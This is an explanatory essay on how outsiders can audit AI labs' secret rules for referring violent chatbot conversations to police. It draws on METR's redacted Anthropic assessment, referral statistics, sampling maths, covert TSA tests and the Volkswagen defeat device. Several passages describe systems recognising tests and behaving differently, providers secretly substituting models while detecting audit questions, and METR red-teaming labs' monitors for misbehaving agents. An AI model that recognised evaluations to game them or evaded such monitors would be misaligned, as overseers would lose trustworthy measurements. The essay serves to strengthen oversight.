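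Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny reported that on one of the main public measurements, which combines scores from many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

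METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders have much less evidence for this estimate. Brinsa noted that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, since people can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate.

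### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens by stating that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

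METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, although some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers therefore learned that METR saw no clear bottleneck, but they could not check its reasoning.

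A similar right would be very useful in an audit of police referrals. If a lab removed a paragraph on how reviewers handle threats against family members, the auditor could tell readers how much the conclusion depended on it. An evader would learn almost nothing from this, but without it readers would have to guess whether the lab had removed a trivial detail or a description of its worst failure.

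Anthropic made redactions to protect itself from competitors, while a lab that hid its referral criteria would be keeping them from evaders. A referral audit might contain both kinds of secret, and the lab could be tempted to present a commercial secret as a safety one. The auditor could label each redaction as protecting either the public or the business. The lab would then struggle to justify redacting its overall error rates on safety grounds.

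A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic refused. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, admitted the drawback of the redactions in a letter to the committee: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a need to keep material from the public "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to Parliament, and asked for a private copy by 11 December.

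Byrne's request is reasonable in principle, since a second confidential reader could catch a mistake or a biased reading without making anything public. But a parliamentary committee has many members and staff, and it may lack the expertise to judge the data. A small team from another evaluator would probably be safer and better. Under the EU's rules, the second reader is a regulator, which automatically receives the full audit.

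### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's sharpest disagreement was over the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reported that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's best estimate was slightly under two, which it suspected was too high, but it called a figure above two "plausible".

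METR calculated from the private figures that one key indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If a threshold is 2 and the best estimate is 1.97 with wide uncertainty, saying that the company is below the threshold misleads without being a lie, because it hides how close the call is.

A lab could easily do the same with police referrals. It might announce that no dismissed case met its standard for a credible and imminent threat, even though reviewers had narrowly decided against reporting 30 of them. An auditor could publish the number of close calls and how often a second reviewer would have decided differently, without describing any of the cases.

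METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

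METR had disagreed with Anthropic in public before. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

That review also shows how a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. The February report relied heavily on non-public material, which Anthropic had summarised instead of including, so METR had no specific redactions to comment on. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether leaving the material out was appropriate. An auditor who may comment only on redacted passages will miss whatever the lab left out of the report. This is why Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the August report on the assumption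 that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but an auditor who had relied on the company's own account during those months would have approved a faulty safeguard.

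### What a reader can conclude without the evidence

An auditor's approval is useful only if the auditor would probably have withheld it from a lab that had failed. Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability *r* that a lab follows its referral rule. The auditor approves a lab that follows its rule with probability *a*, and one that does not with probability *b*. After an approval, the reader should believe that the lab follows its rule with probability

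*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

If *r* is 70% and *a* is 95%, approval from a strict auditor who would wrongly approve 30% of failing labs raises the reader's confidence to 88%, while approval from a lenient one who would approve 90% of them raises it only to 71%. These figures are invented, but they show why "an independent auditor found no problems" can be almost worthless. Readers need some evidence about *b*, such as the auditor's record of finding faults or its results on cases with known answers.

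METR's public criticism suggests that it would not approve everything. Readers who suspect that an auditor is too friendly also have more reason to believe its criticism than its approval, because a friendly auditor has little reason to invent a fault. But a finding of rapid acceleration may not hurt Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down because progress is so fast, and White mentioned that campaign when responding to METR's findings. Fast progress may also appeal to investors.

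Redaction also makes METR's conclusion harder to challenge. Mowshowitz acknowledged that a reader using only publicly released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain. Someone who distrusts METR therefore cannot settle the matter with public data, because the secret data may change the answer. METR wrote, in a passage quoted by Brinsa, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

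A reader can reasonably conclude that METR, a competent outside team, saw a great deal of internal evidence and thought the acceleration was real. Readers can have much less confidence in the exact size of the acceleration and the share due to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but his agreement is weak confirmation because Anthropic had interpreted much of the same evidence for METR.

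### Who controls the auditor

Anthropic has gradually given up some of its control over METR's reviews. For the first review, in October 2025, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its methods would not stop a developer from gaming the review. When METR (2026) tested a new Claude model before its release in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

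In October, Anthropic could still veto another METR review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that the company made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence an author who wants to publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions under the terms it announced that month.

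The table compares the EU's rules with the terms of METR's November assessment.

| Design choice | EU platform audit | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The platform | Anthropic, by offering access |
| Who pays | The platform | METR's own funders; Anthropic gave free AI use |
| Access to evidence | A legal right to all relevant data | Anthropic could decline requests |
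| Who makes redactions | The platform, on grounds set by law | Anthropic, for any non-public information |
| Who else gets the full version | The Commission and a national regulator | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
| Can the auditor say that a redaction matters? | No explicit right | Yes |

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can send METR away. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. However, the TD Bank case showed that even examiners with legal powers can know about a failing for years without making the bank fix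 it.

SE Gyges also doubted METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. It refuses cash from labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell AI use. SE Gyges traced part of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

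None of this shows that METR changed a finding. SE Gyges conceded that parts of the funding argument were inference, and wrote before Anthropic gave up its veto. METR has also become less dependent on any single lab for money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. But it still can't evaluate labs unless they give it access, which is a subtler pressure.

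Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The EU's limit on consecutive years of auditing and its ban on related work before and after an audit would be sensible additions. Using several evaluators also helps. Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, but it chose all three. A lab would have much less influence if a regulator picked at random from a list of approved auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

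An auditor can also leak secrets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. Anthropic gives METR's team equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This can keep secrets on the company's systems, but may also let the company see which files the auditor opens. For a referral audit, the lab could hand over a large batch of records on a computer with no outside connection, so it wouldn't know which ones the auditor read.

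### Letting the auditor choose the files

A confidential auditor of police referrals should choose its own case files, since a lab could hand over only the good ones. If the auditor draws 300 at random and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cases in the pool contain one. The general formula for a sample of *n* cases, when a share *m* of the pool contains mistakes, is

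chance of finding no mistake = (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *m* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance is about 5%.

The auditor must also choose the right set of dismissed flags to sample. In the earlier invented example, two rounds of human review cut 100,000 flags to a handful and wrongly dismissed ten real threats. A random sample of 300 from all the dismissed flags would have only a 3% chance of including any of the ten. But five of them were among the 995 cases that passed the first review and were dismissed in the second. A random sample of 300 from those cases would have an 83% chance of including at least one real threat, and the auditor could even read all 995.

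SE Gyges considered METR, with about 35 employees, much too small to check a company with thousands of staff and millions of users. This kind of audit would be more feasible. A team as large as METR's, working for as long, would have about 1,100 hours, far too few to read all 100,000 flags. But spending half an hour on each of the 995 closest cases would take only about 500 hours, leaving the rest for a random sample of the other flags and interviews with reviewers.

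Reading files still doesn't reveal threats that the software never flagged. METR has tested other systems directly. It reports that in two separate exercises, its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses both times. Those systems look for misbehaving AI rather than dangerous users, but the exercises suggest that outsiders invited by a lab can run tests its ordinary terms forbid, and may find problems its own staff missed.

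### Proposals for auditing AI labs

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper proposes that outside auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify labs' claims about safety and security. Auditors would also state how much confidence their work deserves, using four assurance levels. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time, while the highest requires continuous checking that would hold up even if the lab tried to deceive the auditor.

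On that scale, METR's assessment looks closer to the bottom than the top, because it lasted 11 weeks and Anthropic could refuse requests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's look at OpenAI's protocols would probably rank lower still, since the minister mentioned no access to case files. A published level would help readers distinguish these audits from one in which the auditor had searched the lab's systems for hidden records, without giving evaders anything useful.

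The highest level would be expensive and intrusive, and permanent access to private conversations would worry many of the users the audit is meant to protect. A lower level may be enough for most questions about referrals. An auditor needs only dated documents to confirm when a lab changed its criteria, but it needs access to the systems that create the records, ideally before any dispute begins, to establish that nobody deleted a dismissed case.

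According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Repeatable tests would ease the problem METR's readers face. For example, two auditors could reread the same dismissed cases without knowing each other's results. If they reached similar conclusions, the public would have more reason to trust those conclusions, and the cases could stay secret.

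## Published statistics: what referral counts can and cannot prove

A lab can publish statistics without hiring an auditor or exposing anyone's conversations. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 police referrals between July and September. It also promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026.

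### What the figure of 200 supports

The figure supports the modest claim that OpenAI calls the police a little more than twice a day on average. Outsiders have less data on Anthropic, and journalists had to count its reports using one city's police records.

OpenAI gave less evidence for its larger claim, that the referrals are disrupting violent plots. Rijo noted that, besides the report of the Brazilian arrest, the company linked only to one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking is serious but not obviously a violent plot, and two cases that OpenAI chose itself are weak evidence about the other 198 or so. The company did not disclose how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or which countries and agencies received them. Police may not tell OpenAI what happened after a referral, but the company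 could at least publish how often they did.

The most important missing number is how many cases OpenAI's investigators considered and declined to refer. They sent 80% of cases to the police if they considered 250, but only 1% if they considered 20,000. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with both rates, which would mean very different thresholds.

OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter either. When the first report appears, people will compare its count with the 200, and a change will be hard to interpret. The table shows hypothetical ways referrals could double.

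| Invented quarter | Conversations | Flags | Full investigations | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Twice as many users | 200 million | 200,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| More sensitive software | 100 million | 200,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| More reviewers | 100 million | 100,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Looser referral standard | 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | 400 |

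A reader cannot tell these apart from the last column alone, but having all four columns removes most of the ambiguity. A real rise in violent talk would still look the same as more sensitive detectors, so the lab would also have to publish the dates when it changed them.

OpenAI has not promised any of these figures. It committed to "relevant data" and "meaningful findings", and Rijo pointed out that this lets the company decide what is meaningful. The announcement did not commit it to publishing counts of referrals by country, account bans or chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. OpenAI could also count its warnings to families. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if the company deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

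The report will include anonymised examples, which could help readers understand how staff reason about a difficult case. But OpenAI will choose the examples, and it is unlikely to choose its worst decisions.

### The better tables OpenAI already publishes

OpenAI publishes much more detail about government requests for user data. Its report for July to December 2025 lists the requests it received, the requests for which it disclosed data and the number of accounts affected. It received ten emergency requests in that period and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

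A table of police referrals could follow the same format, with columns for cases considered, cases referred and accounts involved. It would show how selective the company was without describing any conversations.

According to the same page, OpenAI sent 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that passes such reports to the police. That is over 300 times the rate of its referrals for violence. American law obliges companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, whereas referrals for violence are voluntary, so the ratio does not show that child abuse is 300 times as common on ChatGPT as planned violence.

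In its child safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI explained that its total of 126,597 includes supplemental reports and that it may submit several reports about one user or one piece of content. The number of people involved is therefore probably lower, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it. The 200 police referrals may also involve fewer than 200 people, because OpenAI has not explained whether it counts a follow-up message about the same user as another referral.

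Child safety reports all go to the same body, which publishes its own count for each company, so a company that exaggerated its total would be easy to catch. Referrals for violence are harder to check because they go to many police forces in several countries, and no one adds them up.

### California's yearly count of crisis messages

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, will require a published referral count from 2027. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which it defines by what a system can do, including whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect SB 243 to cover some general-purpose chatbots too.

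If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, the chatbot must show a message pointing them to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these messages it issued in the previous calendar year, and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal users. The office must post data from the reports on its website, so the first published counts should cover 2026.

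These figures will be a poor guide to escalation. They leave out threats against other people, and software can issue the message without a human reading the conversation. The law also requires operators to count messages instead of users, so one person who sees the message 40 times counts the same as 40 people who each see it once. Operators must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" but need not report an error rate. Because the law allows "only the information listed" in their reports, they would have to publish any missing context, such as their number of users, elsewhere.

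Another California bill would have come much closer to producing a statistic on escalation. It covered users' statements of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to pause its replies until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. From 2028, operators would have reported every credible statement their systems detected and any action they took in response to a pause. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate in June 2026, when its author cancelled the final committee hearing, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site.

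In September 2026 California's governor signed Adam's Law, which protects children who use companion chatbots but doesn't change the yearly count. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator to alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line when it finds a "credible and imminent threat" that the child will attempt suicide or self-harm. That wording is very close to OpenAI's standard for police referrals, but operators don't have to publish how often they find such a threat.

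Under an earlier draft, the state's attorney general would have published an annual report on audits and given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final law includes neither, though large operators must have an independent child safety audit by 2029 and post a high-level summary.

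### Counting the threats that nobody flagged

These figures count only what software or staff noticed. If a detector began missing half the threats it used to catch, the lab would report fewer flags and referrals, and its users might look more peaceful. To estimate what the detector misses, someone has to read a random sample of the conversations it did not flag.

The difficulty is how many they would have to read. As with an auditor's sample of case files, the chance that *n* random conversations include no threats is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *m* is now the share of unflagged conversations that are real threats. To find the largest *m* that is still plausible after a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

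*n* ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is almost exactly −*m*, so

*m* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a reader finds no threats in *n* random conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If they find one, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

To show that fewer than one unflagged conversation in a million is a threat, a lab would need to review a sample of 3 million and find no threats. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working for a year.

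Even that would prove very little in the invented example, where only 100 of 100 million conversations are threats. Missing one conversation in a million would mean missing all 100 threats, so a clean sample of 3 million would only just rule out a detector that caught nothing. To show that the detector missed fewer than ten threats, the lab would need a clean sample of about 30 million.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise every threat they see. They cannot know who will act, so at best the sample measures how often the detector misses conversations that a careful reader would have escalated. Almost everyone whose conversation they read would be harmless, which is a serious objection to reading samples at scale. A lab could reduce the intrusion by having a more capable AI model read the sample and pass only doubtful conversations to people, but threats that both models overlook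 would not be counted as misses.

### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

A detector gives most harmless conversations a very low score, so a threat it misses is more likely to score just below the cut-off than near zero. An auditor can therefore look for missed threats by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the cut-off.

In the invented example, 20 threats score below the high cut-off and are missed. Of these, 19 score between the middle and high cut-offs, along with 90,000 harmless conversations. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed threat, an auditor who sampled evenly from everything below the high cut-off would have to read about 14 million conversations. An auditor who sampled only between the middle and high cut-offs would have to read about 13,000, which would take roughly 1,100 hours, about as long as METR's team spent at Anthropic.

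An auditor can still estimate the total from an uneven sample by giving each threat a weight. Divide the conversations into bands by score. If band *h* contains *N<sub>h</sub>* conversations and the auditor reads *n<sub>h</sub>* of them and finds *x<sub>h</sub>* threats, then

estimated missed threats = Σ *x<sub>h</sub>* *N<sub>h</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>*.

Suppose the auditor reads one in ten conversations near the cut-off and one in 10,000 of the other conversations. Finding two threats near the cut-off gives an estimate of 20 for that band, but finding a single threat among the others adds 10,000 to the total estimate. The method is unbiased, but one chance find in a thinly sampled band can account for most of the total.

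The saving also depends on the detector's scores, which are part of what the auditor is meant to test. An evader's conversations may score close to zero if the detector does not recognize the wording. If the auditor read 10,000 of the 99 million lowest-scoring conversations and found nothing, the rule of three would still allow for almost 30,000 threats among them. It would therefore be sensible to look for threats in other ways too, such as ranking the conversations with a different company's classifier or sampling more heavily from accounts that other users had complained about.

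The sampling plan has to stay confidential because it reveals the cut-off and which conversations auditors rarely read. An evader who knew that auditors read one in ten conversations in one range and one in 10,000 below it would aim for the lower range. The lab's reviewers should not see the plan until they have made their decisions, or they could take special care with cases that an auditor was likely to reread. The auditor can safely publish the total number of conversations read, the estimate and its margin of error. A regulator could hold a dated copy of the plan so that the auditor could not quietly change it after seeing the results.

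### How researchers checked a secret tax formula

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. It audits only about 0.54% of tax returns (Schofield, 2023, *Weekend Reads*). It has long chosen them with an algorithm that predicts which taxpayers have misreported their income or credits, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). American tax law lets the agency keep its selection standards secret if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Jacob Goldin, a tax law professor, compared the algorithms to the recipe for Coca-Cola in Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*.

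The IRS also audits a random sample of returns. Ordinary audits can find misreporting only in the returns the formula selects. The random audits give an unbiased estimate of how much there is in the rest, so researchers can use them to judge the formula.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used such data to test whether the formula treated Black taxpayers differently. The team included Goldin, other academics and economists from the Treasury, which oversees the IRS. The Miami Herald reported that they analysed more than 148 million returns and 780,000 audits from 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the team predicted it from each taxpayer's first and last names and location. Because those predictions are sometimes wrong, it calculated a range instead of a single figure.

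Researchers found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*. These figures imply that the IRS audited roughly 12 to 16 of every 1,000 Black taxpayers and 3 or 4 of every 1,000 others.

A difference in audit rates would not by itself show that the formula was at fault, since one group might underreport more tax than another. So the team simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They found that a formula designed to detect as much underreported tax as possible would not have selected Black taxpayers for audit at higher rates.

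Much of the disparity came from audits of people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the audits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. The IRS had chosen to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of total unpaid tax. It had practical reasons, since these audits take five hours on average, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. In the version of their study published in 2025, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that targeting total unpaid tax would cost more per audit but uncover more noncompliance.

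Daniel Ho, another member of the team, thought the disparity was unlikely to be intentional. In May 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial work supported the conclusion that it might audit Black taxpayers more than their share of the population would suggest. That September, he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce its audits by mail of people claiming the credit.

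The researchers found a serious fault in a secret rule and helped change it without the IRS publishing the formula. They needed confidential access to individual records but published only rates and comparisons. A tax cheat could learn a little from the study, such as that the IRS was reluctant to audit complicated returns, but tax advisers surely knew that already.

One cause they identified was the goal of minimising the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct. Audits of Black taxpayers tended to rise when the formula was designed to meet that goal. An AI lab would be setting a similar goal if it judged its reviewers by how many referrals the police confirmed. Reviewers would have a reason to favour threats that are easy to confirm over those that are most dangerous, and the burden might fall on particular groups of users.

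The method will not transfer perfectly. A tax audit usually establishes what someone owed, but a reviewer can only guess what a user will do. Police referrals are also far rarer than tax audits. If a group made up 10% of users, a fair process would produce about 20 of 200 referrals from that group, but the number could easily fall anywhere from 12 to 28 by chance alone. Researchers looking for bias would do better to study flags and human reviews, which are much more numerous.

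### What detailed tables give away

More detailed statistics would help critics, but they can also reveal the threshold. If a lab published its referrals by country every quarter, a user in a small country who had typed a threat in August and then saw no referrals listed there would know that the threat had fallen below the threshold or gone unnoticed. A table by type of threat could be worse. If the lab sent 90% of threats that named a victim to human review, but only 4% of those that did not, readers would learn how much naming a victim raises the chance of review. Comparing two editions of the table could also reveal what the lab had changed in between.

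Delaying publication reduces some of these risks without making the figures less precise. Under SB 243, a crisis message that a chatbot issued in January 2026 will not enter a report until at least July 2027. But the Tumbler Ridge shooter attacked eight months after OpenAI's ban, so a lab's mistake in applying its rule could lead to deaths long before the figures came out. Delay also fails to protect the threshold unless the lab changes it before the figures are published.

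Coarse categories hide more but are less precise. A lab can group small countries into regions, or print "fewer than ten" instead of a small number. OpenAI's "over 200" is also coarse. If it covers anything from 201 to 249, reporting "over 200" for two successive quarters could hide a rise of nearly 24%.

A lab can also add random noise to each figure before publishing it. Under a standard called differential privacy, adding or removing one case may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is a number the publisher chooses. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise. For a simple count, the usual method keeps the noise within about 3/ε in either direction 95% of the time. If ε is 0.5, the published figure will usually be within six of the true one. An error of six hardly matters on 200 referrals, where it is 3%, but it makes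 the figure for a country with four referrals useless. The noise would also prevent a police force from checking the lab's count exactly against its own.

Adding noise to published counts protects individual cases much better than it protects the escalation rule. If the lab sent 9,000 of 10,000 threats with a named victim to review, and 400 of 10,000 without one, an error of six in either figure would still make it obvious that naming a victim matters. The lab could hide this by merging the two categories, but then critics could not tell from the statistics whether it was neglecting threats without a named victim. A confidential auditor could see the separate figures and check.

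## Sealed tests: airport screening, diesel emissions and chatbots

An auditor can also test a secret rule by inventing conversations and deciding in advance which ones the lab ought to escalate. The auditor then types them in from ordinary accounts and checks which ones the lab escalates. Since the auditor planted the threats, nobody has to read millions of real conversations to find one that the software missed. The auditor must keep the test conversations secret from the lab beforehand, so the collection is called a sealed test suite.

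US officials have tested airport security this way for decades. The Volkswagen diesel scandal showed what can go wrong when a company can recognise the test.

### Undercover tests at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers and bags at American airports. The inspector general of its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, is an internal watchdog who sends staff through checkpoints with mock weapons and explosives. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004.

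In 2015 ABC News reported that TSA screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. One tester set off a metal detector, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The Department of Homeland Security reassigned the TSA's acting head, Melvin Carraway, and called for immediate reforms, according to Fortune (2015). The TSA retrained its screeners and stopped sending randomly chosen passengers through faster lanes with lighter checks.

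Seventy tests are very few for a system that screens hundreds of millions of people a year, but they were enough to show that screeners missed most such items. If the tests were independent, the true catch rate was probably between 1% and 12%. The inspector general, Roth (2015), told Congress that the testers were auditors without special training, and that the results were consistent across eight airports. They tested each checkpoint as a whole and found failures in the technology, the procedures and the people. An auditor should also test a lab's escalation process as a whole, since either the software or a reviewer can miss a threat.

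The figure of 67 out of 70 came from officials who had been briefed on a secret report. The inspector general's public summaries are much vaguer. After another round of tests in 2017, the inspector general disclosed that it had found vulnerabilities and made eight recommendations, but kept the results classified (DHS OIG, 2017). *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited a source who said screening had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." A rate near 80% would be an improvement on 2015, unless the 2017 tests were easier. *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS OIG, 2022) reported weaknesses but again withheld the details.

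An attacker could learn from the leaked figure that checkpoints were weak, but not which items got through or how testers had hidden them. An overall failure rate helps an attacker more when it is high. But keeping results secret takes pressure off the people who should fix the problem. GAO (2019) found that the TSA sometimes took up to seven months just to choose which office would start addressing a vulnerability found in its own covert tests.

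More recently, secrecy kept a finding from the agency that was supposed to act on it. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the department classified a key result of its latest airport tests as top secret in September 2025 and restricted it to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. The inspector general issued the final report that November. By March 2026 the TSA had not formally responded, although the homeland security secretary had told lawmakers it had carried out every recommendation.

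An auditor should therefore agree, before testing a lab, which overall figures it will publish and who at the lab will receive the details.

### How Volkswagen recognised the test

Car regulators used to rely on a laboratory test in which a car ran on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule let regulators compare one model with another, but it also let Volkswagen write software that recognised the test. The software checked signals such as the car's speed, how long the engine had run and whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. It switched the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases.

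The cars passed official tests for years. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but regulators' own tests still found high emissions. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

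Volkswagen did not need to see any secret questions, because the setting gave the test away. An auditor's accounts could be just as obvious to a lab if the auditor opened them all in one week, paid with one card and used them only to discuss violence. Suppose a lab recognises a share *t* of the tests and handles those perfectly, but follows its rule in only a share *a* of other cases. The auditor will measure

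*t* + (1 − *t*)*a*.

A lab that follows its rule 80% of the time, but recognises half the tests and passes all of those, would score 90%. The lab might not intend to cheat, since a manager who knows an audit will take place in March may put more reviewers on duty then.

### Research on companies that fool their auditors

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a similar fraud, in which a company that sells access to AI models bills customers for one model but answers with a cheaper one. The company could hide this by detecting an auditor's benchmark questions and sending only those to the advertised model, or by switching between the two models at random.

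Auditors can sometimes detect the swap from the answers alone. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a known substitute answers and calculating in advance how many questions the audit will need. With *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and checks whether the company's answers are plausible for that model. The method has to allow for harmless differences in how companies run the same model, or it would wrongly flag honest companies.

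These methods work because every question gets an answer. But users normally see no sign that their conversation has been escalated to a human reviewer, so an auditor would have to look up the result in the lab's records, which the lab could alter.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) deals with altered results. Its subject is tests for unfair treatment of different groups, where changing a few answers can be enough to hide the unfairness. One defence is for the auditor to include some questions, called canaries, whose true answers it already knows. If the company alters *m* of *n* answers, the auditor has *k* canaries, and *q* is the chance of noticing that a canary's answer is false, then

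chance of detecting the manipulation = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose a lab falsifies 10 of 200 results and the auditor always notices when a canary's result is false. With 20 canaries, the auditor has a 64% chance of catching the lab, and with 60 it has a 95% chance. The visible steps of escalation could serve as canaries. If the lab's records show a ban but the tester can still log in, the records are wrong.

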